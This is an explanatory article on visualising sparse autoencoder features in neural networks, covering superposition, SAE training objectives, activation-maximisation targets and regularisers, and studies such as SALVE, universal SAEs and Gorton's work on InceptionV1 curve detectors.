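# Feature visualisation of sparse autoencoder features

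## Neurons, directions and sparse autoencoder features

Feature visualisation is a way to find out what a chosen part of a neural network responds to. Researchers create an image or text that activates the part as strongly as possible, then examine the result. They developed the method on image classifiers, where the chosen part was usually a single neuron. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so the images made for one neuron may show both cats and cars. Researchers can instead study the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to reconstruct the activity of one layer from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They hope that each feature responds to one kind of thing, which would make the images or texts created for it easier to interpret.

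Evidence about a neuron or an SAE feature can come from dataset examples as well as from inputs optimised to activate it. Dataset examples are existing images or texts on which it is active, often those with the highest activation. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, gives the main reason for also using optimisation, which is that it separates what causes a neuron to fire from what merely accompanies the cause. If the dogs in a set of photographs mostly stand on grass, ranking the photographs by activation will not show whether the neuron responds to the dog or the grass. An image optimised from random noise should acquire grass only if grass raises the activation.

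Dataset examples have the advantage of showing weak responses as well as strong ones, while optimisation tends to produce a single extreme case. *Feature Visualization* describes a neuron whose first optimised image contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that it responded to the top of a dog's head. Some further images, which the optimiser had to make different from one another, had no eyes, and the dataset examples pointed to fur texture (one was a spoon with roughly the colour and texture of dog fur). Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, divide the work between the two methods in much the same way. They use visualisation to establish a causal link, and dataset examples to test how the neuron behaves in practice and whether a second kind of stimulus also activates it.

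### Neurons and directions

A layer turns each input into a list of numbers called an activation vector. In a layer of 512 neurons, the vector has 512 coordinates, one for each neuron. A direction is a weighted combination of the layer's neurons. Its value for a given input is the sum of the neurons' activations, each multiplied by its weight. A single neuron is the direction in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0.

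Early work on image models disagreed about whether neurons are easier to interpret than other directions. *Feature Visualization* recounts that Szegedy and colleagues found random directions about as meaningful as neurons, while Bau, Zhou and colleagues found neurons interpretable more often. The article also reports from experience that random directions often seem interpretable, though less often than neurons.

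*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) explains why whether individual neurons are meaningful should depend on the layer. Many layers apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which makes the network somewhat more likely to align concepts with individual neurons. The residual stream of a transformer, the running vector to which each block adds its output, has no such function. Multiplying this vector by an invertible matrix, and undoing the change in the weights that follow, would give it different coordinates without changing the model's output. There is therefore little reason to expect a single coordinate of the residual stream to mean anything, and many SAEs are applied to the residual stream.

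The working assumption behind SAEs is that networks represent concepts as directions. When concept $i$ is present with strength $s_i$, it adds $s_i$ times its direction $v_i$ to the activation vector, which is the sum of these contributions. Papers in this field use "feature" both for a property that the network represents and for the SAE unit that should capture it, though the two may not match.

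### Superposition

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated kinds of input. The standard example is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues used feature visualisation to rule out a subtle property shared by cats and cars, because the images show whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are not rare. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, cites a study by Geva and colleagues in which neurons of a small language model fired on an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns each.

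Superposition is the leading explanation. It is the representation of more concepts than a layer has neurons, by directions that overlap. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but for a number of *almost* perpendicular ones that grows exponentially with $n$. The price is interference. If all the directions have length 1, reading off concept $j$ along its own direction gives

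$$v_j \cdot x = s_j + \sum_{i \neq j} s_i \,(v_i \cdot v_j),$$

so every other concept that happens to be present leaks into the reading in proportion to its overlap with $v_j$. When concepts are sparse, meaning that any one input contains few of them, most terms of the sum are zero most of the time. A nonlinear function can then filter out much of the small leakage that remains.

Elhage and colleagues observed this in very small networks trained to represent five synthetic features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four, arranged as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. They say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. One suggestive case comes from InceptionV1,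 where Olah and colleagues found a fairly clean car detector in one layer and saw that the next layer spreads the car concept over several neurons that mainly detect dogs.

Superposition implies polysemantic neurons by a counting argument. Every concept's direction must put weight on at least one neuron, so if there are more concepts than neurons, at least two concepts must put weight on the same neuron.

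Polysemantic neurons do not necessarily imply superposition, though. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) points out that neurons also become polysemantic when a network has enough dimensions for all its features but their directions are rotated away from the neuron axes. For example, two concepts at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) fit into two neurons without overlap, but each neuron still carries weight for both.

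Bricken and colleagues give a less obvious case, in which a model has one neuron that can only be on or off. The input holds one of four equally likely features, and each calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the model predicts that token perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise gives three tokens equal probability, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both the first and second features, the model always gives two tokens equal probability, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. This was part of the reason they stopped trying to build language models whose neurons each respond to one feature, and instead decomposed the activations of ordinary models after training.

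### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE attempts that decomposition. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, write it as an encoder and a decoder. With the usual ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers by zero, the two are

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}.$$

Here $x$ is the layer's activation vector, $f(x)$ is a much longer list of feature activations, and $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt vector. An SAE feature is one entry of $f(x)$ together with its weights. Its row of $W_{enc}$ and its bias determine when it is active. Its column of $W_{dec}$, called the decoder direction, is what it adds to the rebuilt vector. Many papers call an SAE feature a latent.

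Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x).$$

The reconstruction term is the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The sparsity term is an L1 penalty, which penalises total feature activation, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the reconstruction term. The loss has no term for whether a feature makes sense to a person. Researchers have found that SAE features often do make sense, and this must come from the data and the network.

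The penalty as written can be reduced without changing the autoencoder's output. For example, halving a feature's encoder weights and bias while doubling its decoder column halves the penalty on that feature. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, prevented this by fixing every feature direction at length 1, and also used the same weights for the encoder and decoder. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, instead multiplied each activation in the penalty by the length of the feature's decoder column, and treated that product as the feature's activation.

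A second defect, which is harder to remove, is that the L1 penalty pushes the activations of features that should be active towards zero, because it penalises the size of activations as well as their number. Two common variants avoid this. The TopK variant keeps the $k$ largest encoder values for each input, sets the rest to zero and uses no sparsity penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. The JumpReLU variant of Rajamanoharan and colleagues sets a value to zero if it falls below a threshold learned for that feature and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

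Both ideas remain in use. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) uses TopK to avoid the shrinkage. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines the two, selecting the largest values across a whole batch during training and applying a fixed threshold after training.

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. Their largest SAE had 131,072 features, but they studied most closely one with 4,096. They chose the plain encoder partly because a more sophisticated algorithm might recover features that the language model cannot use. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to about 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token (a word or piece of a word). The rebuilt vectors accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals, so visualisations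 of these features may miss up to 35% of it. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were "dead", meaning that they did not activate once in a sample of 10 million tokens, so that sample contains no dataset examples for them.

### A layer with two neurons

In a simple example, a layer has two neurons and represents three concepts. When each concept appears alone and at full strength, the activation vectors are A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.71, 0.71), where 0.71 is 1/√2 rounded, so that C has length 1. The three directions share two dimensions, which is superposition. Neuron 1 is polysemantic because it activates at 1 for A and 0.71 for C, and neuron 2 is polysemantic because it does the same for B and C.

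We now add an SAE with three features. The first has encoder weights (1, −1) and zero bias, so it computes neuron 1 minus neuron 2 and sets negative results to zero. The second has weights (−1, 1) and zero bias. The third has weights (1, 1) and a bias of −1.1, so it fires only if the sum of the two neurons exceeds 1.1.

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
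| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |

Each feature fires for only one concept, so it is monosemantic, at least in the loose sense of responding to one kind of input. The third feature's activation for C is only about 0.31, because the bias that stops it from firing for A and B also subtracts 1.1 from the sum of 1.41. Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe the same underestimate in ReLU encoders generally. A JumpReLU with no bias and a threshold of 1.1 would still give zero for A and B but leave C at 1.41.

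The decoder rescales these values. With columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and roughly (2.25, 2.25), and zero decoder bias, it rebuilds all three vectors exactly. Templeton and colleagues multiply a feature's activation by the length of its decoder column. The third column is about 3.18 long, so the third feature's activation for C becomes 0.31 times 3.18, or 1, the same as the others. A feature's encoder weights and decoder direction can also point different ways. Feature 1, which detects A, has encoder weights (1, −1) but decoder direction (1, 0).

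The sparsity term makes a third feature useful. Two features that copied the neurons could rebuild C as 0.71 of A plus 0.71 of B, with a penalty proportional to 1.41. A dedicated feature can rebuild C with a penalty proportional to 1.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a ReLU feature always fires on one side of a flat boundary. This limits what a single feature can isolate. In the toy layer the boundary is a straight line, and the line for feature 3 passes between C and the other two concepts only because C lies beyond the segment joining A to B. If C were at (0.5, 0.5), the midpoint of that segment, no single ReLU feature could isolate it.

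The clean results in the table also depend on the concepts occurring one at a time. If A and B occur together, the layer's vector is (1, 1), which is identical to C at 1.41 times its usual strength. Features 1 and 2 are then both zero and feature 3 is 0.9. No encoder could tell the two cases apart from that vector alone. If A and B rarely occur together in the data, the mistake is rare and has little effect on the SAE's overall performance, but an optimiser that maximises one of these features may produce vectors that the data would not.

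## Activation maximisation with an SAE feature as the target

Activation maximisation is feature visualisation by gradient ascent on a continuous input, usually an image. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, credit the idea to Erhan, Bengio and colleagues. Let $I$ be the image, $x(I)$ the activation vector it produces in the chosen layer, and $t(I)$ the target, which is the number the optimiser should make as large as possible. Traditionally the target is the activation of one neuron. The aim is to find

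$$I^* = \arg\max_I \; t(I).$$

The search starts from an image of random noise. A forward pass through the network gives the value of the target. A backward pass gives its gradient, which has one entry for each colour value of each pixel and shows how much the target would rise if that value rose slightly. The image then takes a small step in the direction of the gradient:

$$I_{s+1} = I_s + \epsilon\,\frac{\partial t}{\partial I}(I_s).$$

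These steps repeat a fixed number of times, or until the activation reaches a chosen level. The backward pass is the same as in training, but the updates change the input and leave the weights fixed. The problem has many local maxima, and gradient ascent finds only one of them.

### Noise and its remedies

Without further constraints, this procedure raises the activation but produces an image that people cannot recognise. Nguyen and colleagues show one that looks like coloured static but that a classifier labels "bell pepper". This happens partly because most possible images look nothing like photographs, and the objective does not exclude them. *Feature Visualization* suggests that strided convolutions and pooling, which shrink the image as it passes through the network, also contribute by creating checkerboard patterns in the gradient. Each step adds some of that pattern to the image, and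 tuning the step size does not remove the noise.

One remedy is to subtract a weighted penalty $\lambda R(I)$ from the target. The L2 penalty is the sum of the squared pixel values, which discourages extreme colours but does not depend on how the pixels are arranged. The total-variation penalty is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1 has the same L2 penalty as the row 0, 0, 1, 1, but its total variation is 3 instead of 1. The total-variation penalty therefore suppresses noise, though it also suppresses real edges and fine textures.

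With random transformations, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image by a small random amount before each step, so the search maximises the feature's average activation over many slightly different versions. This favours shapes that activate the feature in every version over noise patterns that activate it only at one exact alignment.

Fourier parameterisation writes the image as a sum of waves and optimises their coefficients instead of the pixels. The image is $I = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot c)$, where $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns coefficients into an image, $c$ holds the adjustable numbers and $w$ gives low frequencies a larger scale. The optimiser can still reach every image, so the best possible image is unchanged. But under plain gradient ascent, the scaling multiplies each coefficient's rate of change by the square of its scale, so broad shapes develop before fine noise. *Feature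 Visualization* leaves open whether this only speeds up the search or also leads it to a different local maximum. Most of the images in that article took 2,560 steps in this parameterisation, with shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and rescaling by up to 5%.

This recipe works less well on deeper networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that the images it produced for a vision transformer had far more high-frequency content than photographs do. Their method, MACO, treats an image as a sum of waves and separates each wave's magnitude from its phase, which determines where its crests lie. It fixes the magnitudes at their average over natural images and optimises only the phases, so the optimiser cannot add high-frequency energy.

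Fel and colleagues also measured how the constraints affect activation. When they maximised class scores in a transformer called FlexiViT, the full method reached an average score of 5.1. Removing the transparency mask and the two random transformations raised the score to 11.7 but moved the images further from the distribution of natural photographs. The most readable image is therefore not usually the one with the highest activation. In an experiment with 174 participants, MACO images helped people predict which of two partly covered copies of a photograph would activate an output unit more. Images from the older Fourier method gave no significant advantage over seeing no visualisation.

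The strongest remedy is a generator prior, which uses a second network $G$ trained to turn a short code $h$ into a realistic image. Researchers run gradient ascent on the code to maximise $t(G(h)) - \lambda R(h)$. Nguyen and colleagues describe a version with a code of 4,096 numbers, which produces images with natural colours and coherent objects. However, it is hard to tell which network the realism came from. If the generator always draws birds on branches, a branch in the image is no evidence that the target responds to branches.

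### Four targets

To visualise an SAE feature, the program passes the layer's activation vector $x$ through the SAE's encoder and uses the result as the target. Let $w_i$ be feature $i$'s row of encoder weights, $b_i$ its bias and $d_i$ its decoder direction. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of each neuron's activation in $x$ with respect to each pixel value. The chain rule gives the gradient of each possible target.

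| Target | Value | Gradient with respect to the image |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron $j$ | $x_j$ | $J^\top e_j$ |
| SAE feature before its threshold | $z_i = w_i \cdot x + b_i$ | $J^\top w_i$ |
| SAE feature after its threshold | $f_i = \max(0, z_i)$ | $J^\top w_i$ if $z_i > 0$, otherwise $0$ |
| Projection onto the decoder direction | $d_i \cdot x$ | $J^\top d_i$ |

Here $e_j$ is the vector with 1 in position $j$ and 0 elsewhere. The third row is for a ReLU encoder. In a JumpReLU encoder, the feature's learned threshold replaces zero in the condition. In a TopK encoder, the gradient is $J^\top w_i$ only when the feature is among the $k$ largest.

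Every nonzero gradient in the table has the form $J^\top v$ for some direction $v$. The backward pass, penalties, random transformations and Fourier coefficients are the same for any $v$, so an SAE supplies a new direction to visualise without changing the optimiser. Researchers had visualised directions well before SAEs became common. *Feature Visualization* adds a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron and obtains a black-and-white mosaic, but acknowledges that almost nothing was known about how to choose meaningful directions. Fel and colleagues applied MACO to directions that non-negative matrix factorisation, another decomposition method, had found in a ResNet50 image classifier.

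An SAE feature's image therefore has the same weaknesses as a neuron's. It shows one extreme case, and its appearance depends on the regulariser. If the feature's image is easier to interpret than a neuron's image made with the same settings, the difference should come from the direction being maximised.

Using the same settings for neurons and SAE features does not by itself make the comparison fair. Halving a feature's encoder weights halves the target but leaves the penalty unchanged, which has the same effect on the best image as doubling $\lambda$. A neuron's direction always has length 1, while encoder rows can have any length, so a fair comparison should first rescale the encoder rows. MACO avoids this problem because it has no penalty weight.

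None of the four targets requires the layer's other features to stay inactive. Nguyen and colleagues note that maximising a classifier's output for "hartebeest", an African antelope, is likely to activate "impala" strongly as well, because the animals look alike. They suggest maximising a softmax across the layer, which increases when the chosen unit's activation rises relative to the others. For class outputs, however, *Feature Visualization* reports better images from maximising the raw scores, possibly because the optimiser can raise a softmax just by lowering the other classes' scores.

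### Silent features

An SAE feature is inactive on most inputs by design, and a starting image of random noise will probably not activate it. If the target is the feature's value after the threshold, it is then zero for the starting image and all sufficiently similar images. Its gradient is therefore zero, and the search has no information about how to change the image to activate the feature. If the objective includes a penalty, the penalty alone changes the image, usually towards a uniform colour.

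The third feature of the two-neuron layer in the previous section shows this. Its encoder weights are (1, 1) and its bias is −1.1. If the starting image produces activations (0.5, 0.5), the feature's value is −0.1 before the threshold and 0 after it. The target after the threshold gives no gradient, but the target before it gives $J^\top(1, 1)$, and following this gradient raises the sum of the two neurons' activations. Once the sum passes 1.1, the feature fires and the two targets have the same gradient.

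Without a penalty, the same image maximises the feature's value before and after the threshold, provided that some image makes the feature fire. The value before the threshold is usually the better target because it can give a gradient even when the feature is inactive. Another option is to start from a dataset example on which the feature is already active. Avoiding a zero gradient matters especially for TopK encoders, in which a feature with a large positive value still gives no gradient after the threshold if $k$ others are larger.

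Ordinary neurons can have the same problem. *Curve Detectors*, an article in Distill, describes a neuron whose average pre-ReLU value is about −200 and which fires in only 11% of cases. To work around this, the module documented in *Source code for visual.redirect_relu* replaces a model's ReLUs for the first 16 iterations with "redirected" ones, which let a gradient through inactive units. *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization* (2024) proposes activation functions that behave differently in the two passes. Such changes can help with SAE features too, because $J$ passes through all the ReLUs of the image model below the SAE. If many of those are inactive, the gradient may be weak even for the value before the SAE's threshold.

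### Encoder or decoder direction

If an SAE uses the same weights for its encoder and decoder, as in Cunningham et al., the encoder and decoder targets favour the same images. Otherwise the two targets can favour different images.

Feature 1 of the two-neuron layer has encoder weights (1, −1) and decoder direction (1, 0). Suppose an image can contain the concepts A, B and C at strengths $a$, $b$ and $c$, each between 0 and 1. The activation vector is then $(a + 0.71c,\; b + 0.71c)$, and the two targets are

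$$w_1 \cdot x = a - b, \qquad d_1 \cdot x = a + 0.71c.$$

The encoder target is highest when A is at full strength and B is absent, and C makes no difference to it. The decoder target is highest when A and C are both at full strength, so an image optimised for it would show C as well as A, even though C alone does not activate feature 1. In this example the decoder direction is exactly that of neuron 1, so visualising it is the same as visualising the polysemantic neuron that the SAE was supposed to replace.

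Maximising the projection onto the decoder direction causes interference, because every concept that overlaps with that direction increases the projection. An encoder can cancel some of this interference with negative weights.

Those negative weights can also mislead if the layer's neurons can take negative values, as the coordinates of a transformer's residual stream can. Among all activation vectors of length 1, the encoder target for feature 1 is highest at (0.71, −0.71), where it reaches 1.41, compared with 1 for concept A. If an image produced that vector, half of its score would come from a negative value of neuron 2, which none of the three concepts produces. The encoder target is still the right one for finding what activates a feature, while the decoder target finds images that move the layer in the direction that the feature represents in the reconstruction.

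### Where in the image

A convolutional layer has an activation vector at every position of a grid laid over the image, and an SAE can encode each vector with the same weights. The target can be the feature's value at one position or its average over all positions. *Feature Visualization* makes the same distinction between a neuron at one position and a channel, which is the same neuron repeated across the grid, and most of its images maximise a channel. Maximising the value at one position can change only the part of the image that feeds into that position. Maximising the average rewards the pattern wherever it appears, and often fills the image with copies of it.

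Vision transformers cut the image into patches and keep an activation vector, called a token, for each patch. Many also have an extra token, [CLS], that collects information for classification. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) aggregated one coordinate over all the tokens to obtain the equivalent of a channel. Attention lets each token draw on every patch, so targeting a single token does not confine the image to one area. Zhu and Cangelosi's class images for a transformer were more diffuse than those for convolutional networks and lacked clear spatial boundaries.

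The order of averaging and thresholding also matters. Suppose a feature's values before its threshold at four positions are 3, −1, −1 and −1. Applying a ReLU at each position and then averaging gives 0.75. Averaging the activation vectors first and then encoding gives 0, so the feature appears inactive even though one part of the image activates it strongly. The order makes no difference if the target is the feature's value before the threshold.

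### SALVE

*SALVE* (Sparse Autoencoder-Latent Vector Editing; Flovik, 2025) gives a complete implementation for image classifiers. It uses visualisation as one step in a method for finding features and then changing the classifier's weights. Most of the experiments use ResNet-18, a convolutional network, fine-tuned on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes. The SAE's input is the 512 numbers that remain after the network averages its last layer over all positions, so there is no position to choose. In a second model, a vision transformer, the SAE's input is the [CLS] token.

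The objective combines the encoder's output for the chosen feature with two of the penalties above:

$$\max_I \;\; z_i(I) - \lambda_{L2}\lVert I \rVert_2^2 - \lambda_{TV}\,\mathrm{TV}(I).$$

At each step the program pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it by 8 pixels, rescales and rotates it at random, and crops it to 224 by 224 pixels. It then runs the image through the classifier and the encoder and updates the pixels by gradient ascent. Flovik does not give the penalty weights, the ranges of rescaling and rotation, the step size or the number of steps.

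The encoder has no ReLU or other threshold, so its output is always the value $z_i$ in the table above. The search can therefore start from noise without the risk that the feature is inactive. But features can be negative, and Flovik selects the features for each class by the absolute value of their average activation. If a feature is strongly negative for its class, maximising it would show the opposite of the class, so the program should minimise it instead.

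Flovik reports activation maximisation results for one feature, which is strongly associated with the class "golf ball". During optimisation, the image changes from noise to rough circles and then to objects with the dimpled texture of golf balls. Flovik checked other features with Grad-FAM, which computes a heatmap showing which parts of a given photograph influence the feature's activation.

The larger part of the evidence comes from editing the classifier. To suppress a feature, Flovik shrinks each weight $u_{cj}$ from neuron $j$ to class $c$ according to the size of the feature's decoder weight for that neuron:

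$$u'_{cj} = u_{cj}\,\max(0,\; 1 - \alpha\,|d_{ij}|).$$

Suppressing the main "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero but barely affected the other nine classes. The same edit worked on the vision transformer. Suppressing a feature for tower-like shapes lowered accuracy on petrol pumps, some of which are old and column-shaped, but hardly changed it for churches. Flovik calculates how large $\alpha$ must be to bring a class's score to zero for a given photograph, to measure how much the classifier relies on that feature. Ten SAEs trained from different random starts learned different features, yet suppressing the main "church" feature of each had nearly the same effect.

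These edits are good evidence that the neurons with large decoder weights for a feature matter for the class. They are weaker evidence that the golf-ball image is a correct picture of its feature, because the image depends on the encoder weights, while the edit uses only the absolute values of the decoder weights. The setting is also easy. Ten classes fit into 512 dimensions without overlap, so the SAE may not have had much superposition to resolve. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the features overlapped more, and one was active for babies, boys and girls.

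### One feature in several models

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) extend the method to several image models at once in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*. Their SAE has a separate encoder and decoder for each model but one shared set of 6,144 features, which they call concepts. They trained it on the final layers of three models that had learned from different tasks: DinoV2, which learned from images without labels; SigLIP, which learned to match images with text; and ViT, an ordinary vision transformer classifier.

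Each training step picks one model $m$ at random and encodes its activations with a TopK encoder. All three decoders then try to rebuild their own model's activations from that one code, and the loss is the sum of their errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{n} \lVert x^{(n)} - D^{(n)} f^{(m)} \rVert.$$

Only the encoder and decoder of model $m$ are updated. A code from any model must work with all the decoders, which encourages feature 12, for example, to represent the same thing in all three models.

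Thasarathan and colleagues then choose a feature $k$ and make one image for each model, a procedure they call coordinated activation maximisation:

$$I^{(m)*} = \arg\max_I \; f_k^{(m)}(I) - \lambda R(I).$$

The three searches run independently and share only the feature's index, $k$. MACO keeps the images natural. The target is the feature's value after TopK, so as written it gives no gradient until TopK selects feature $k$.

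The images show curves, crosses, round objects, keypads and objects seen from above. Simpler patterns appear at a noticeably larger scale in DinoV2's images than in those of the other models. Heatmaps of photographs had linked one feature to brown grass, but some models' images for that feature also contained birds. Thasarathan and colleagues take this as a sign that animals also influence the feature, which the heatmaps had not shown.

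Such comparisons assume that the feature is the same in each model, and the evidence for that is mixed. More than 1,000 features fire about equally often in all three models, but not necessarily on the same inputs. When a feature fired in DinoV2, it also fired in both other models on the same input only 27% of the time on average, compared with 33% for ViT and 34% for SigLIP. For roughly the hundred features that contribute most to the reconstruction, the figure was between 50% and 80%, so differences between two models' images are easier to interpret for those features. If a feature rarely fires in all three models on the same input, its images may show different things that share only a feature index.

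## Neuron and SAE visualisations compared in image models

Researchers can use the same optimiser to make images for neurons and SAE features, then compare the images. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) does this for the image classifier InceptionV1. Earlier researchers had categorised the neurons in five of its early layers and noted which ones they could not place, so Gorton could compare the SAE features with an existing record.

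Gorton trained an SAE on each of those layers (conv2d0, conv2d1, conv2d2, mixed3a and mixed3b). The first SAE had twice as many features as inputs, the next two had four times as many, and the last two had eight times as many. The training data came from ImageNet, the set of labelled photographs used to train InceptionV1. Most positions in a photograph produce small activations, often because they show only background, so Gorton sampled ten positions from each photograph and made those with large activations more likely to be chosen. Each SAE processed about 5 billion vectors during training.

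For each feature shown, Gorton made an optimised image with the method from *Feature Visualization* and placed it beside dataset examples. A feature can look consistent in its top examples and still respond to unrelated things at lower activations, so Gorton divided the range from zero to the feature's highest observed activation into ten equal intervals and drew random examples from each. Gorton placed the same display for the most similar neuron next to the feature's.

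Lucent, the library Gorton used to make the images, also needed a correction. Its copy of InceptionV1 had a slightly different normalisation step from the original, which significantly changed the model's behaviour.

### Features beside their most similar neurons

Feature 196 of layer conv2d1, which Gorton labels conv2d1/f/196, is a fairly monosemantic detector of brightness gradients, where an image changes from light to dark. The neuron most involved in representing it is neuron 44 of the same layer (conv2d1/n/44). Earlier researchers had been unable to categorise this neuron, and Gorton also found it quite polysemantic. The SAE divides the neuron's activity among several features, including ones for brightness gradients in various orientations, colour contrast, and complex Gabor patterns, which are patches of stripes with a particular angle and spacing.

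The difference is smaller in another pair, where the neuron was already fairly easy to interpret. Neuron 376 of mixed3b responds to boundaries between two regions, and prefers boundaries with fur on one side. The SAE separates these responses into one feature for boundaries in general and another for fur boundaries in the same orientation.

Gorton shows one such pair for each of the five layers, and each time the feature is easier to interpret than the neuron. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the selection started from features that were already clear. Even if neurons and features were equally clear on average, the neuron paired with a clear feature would usually be less clear, and starting from clear neurons would tend to give the opposite result. The pairs establish that some concepts are visible in SAE features and hard to see in any single neuron, but not how common this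 is.

### Curve detectors in the gaps

The evidence from curve detectors depends less on how people interpret images. Ten neurons in mixed3b respond to curves, each most strongly to a particular orientation, and they are probably the most thoroughly studied neurons in InceptionV1. The researchers who first described them made optimised images with a term that rewarded variety, and still got curves every time. One of the researchers sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing how strongly a chosen neuron responded to each. Photographs with strong activations nearly always contained a suitable curve, but many with weak activations appeared unrelated. Curves and imperfect curves together accounted for 55% of the neuron's average activation. Some of the rest may be labelling errors, since a closer look at what had activated the neuron revealed faint curves the labeller had missed.

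The same researchers also drew artificial curves and varied their angle and radius, because photographs have no measured orientation. The best drawings raised a neuron's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Each neuron responded most at its preferred angle and less as the curve turned away from it. The researchers plotted the responses of all ten neurons around a circle and found two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom, where no curve neuron responded strongly.

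Gorton repeated the test with artificial curves on the SAE features of mixed3b. Some features closely matched the known neurons. Others, the "missing" detectors of the title, responded to curves at angles inside the gaps. The test measures the angle at which a feature peaks, and the result does not depend on whether the feature's optimised image looks like a curve.

The heights of the peaks are harder to compare. Gorton gives activations in standard deviations, which makes peaks taller for units that are rarely active. If a unit is either off or fully on, and is on 10% of the time, its "on" value is 3 standard deviations above its average. If it is on 1% of the time, that value is about 10 standard deviations above. SAE features are sparse by design, so a taller peak need not mean a better curve detector. Tests with artificial curves also don't show how a unit responds to other things. The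 photographs from the ten activation intervals are better evidence of that.

It is not clear how many detectors were really missing. A later paper, *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024), mentions evidence that the curve features form a manifold, here a continuous family that changes gradually with angle. If so, a larger SAE might divide the same family into more features, and the number of new detectors would partly reflect the size of the SAE.

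The later paper also compares features across rotations without relying on how their images look. A group crosscoder is an SAE variant that receives the activations for one photograph and predicts the activations for rotated and mirrored copies as well. Each feature's decoder therefore has a separate block of weights for each copy, and Gorton measured how similar the blocks were. A curve feature's blocks matched only after a 360-degree rotation, while a line feature's also matched after 180 degrees, as expected, since a line looks the same upside down. Gorton made the optimised images in this paper from the encoder weights.

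### A neuron that responds to two curves

Some neurons in mixed3b respond to curves in two very different orientations. Earlier researchers called them double-curve detectors and thought they helped fill the gaps between the ordinary curve neurons. Gorton examined one of them, mixed3b/n/359, to see whether the SAE would separate its two curves.

The SAE only partly decomposed the neuron. Three features had large weights on it. Two were monosemantic curve detectors, one for each orientation, but the third, like the neuron, detected both curves. The network may represent the pair of curves as one thing, or the SAE may not have finished the decomposition.

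To find out, Gorton trained two more SAEs with higher sparsity penalties and located the corresponding features in each. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell, while those of the two single-curve features grew. A stronger L1 penalty tends to shrink all activations, so shrinkage alone would not explain the two increases. More likely, the single-curve features took over the part of the reconstruction that the double-curve feature had provided.

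The result supports Gorton's suspicion that the double-curve feature was a failure of the SAE. But if the two curves rarely occur at the same position in photographs, the sparsity penalty favours separate features, whether or not later layers treat the pair as a unit. The test also covers only one neuron and three SAEs.

The double-curve feature shows that a clear visualisation can depend on the SAE's settings. With the default penalty, a researcher who visualised the feature would have found it about as hard to interpret as the original neuron.

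### Branches and later layers

Gorton calls the study a very early report and presents its results as examples. Gorton's impression was that they represent a general trend, but the paper does not try to show this systematically. The features were not randomly sampled, and nobody rated the images without knowing which came from neurons.

Another problem is that the SAEs for the last two layers, mixed3a and mixed3b, were each trained on only part of the layer. From mixed3a onwards, each layer of InceptionV1 consists of parallel branches with different filter sizes. To save computation, Gorton trained the mixed3a SAE only on the 3-by-3 branch and the mixed3b SAE only on the 5-by-5 branch, assuming that a feature would stay within the branch best suited to it.

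Gorton later added an experiment to the paper showing that this assumption was wrong for many features. In an SAE trained on the whole of mixed3b, even the feature most concentrated on the 5-by-5 branch had only about 80% of its positive weight there, and some features had almost none. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, so the choice of branch probably affected them less than most features. The features Gorton had already found remain valid, but the single-branch SAE will have missed others whose directions cross several branches. The encoder of a single-branch SAE also cannot use neurons in the other branches to cancel interference.

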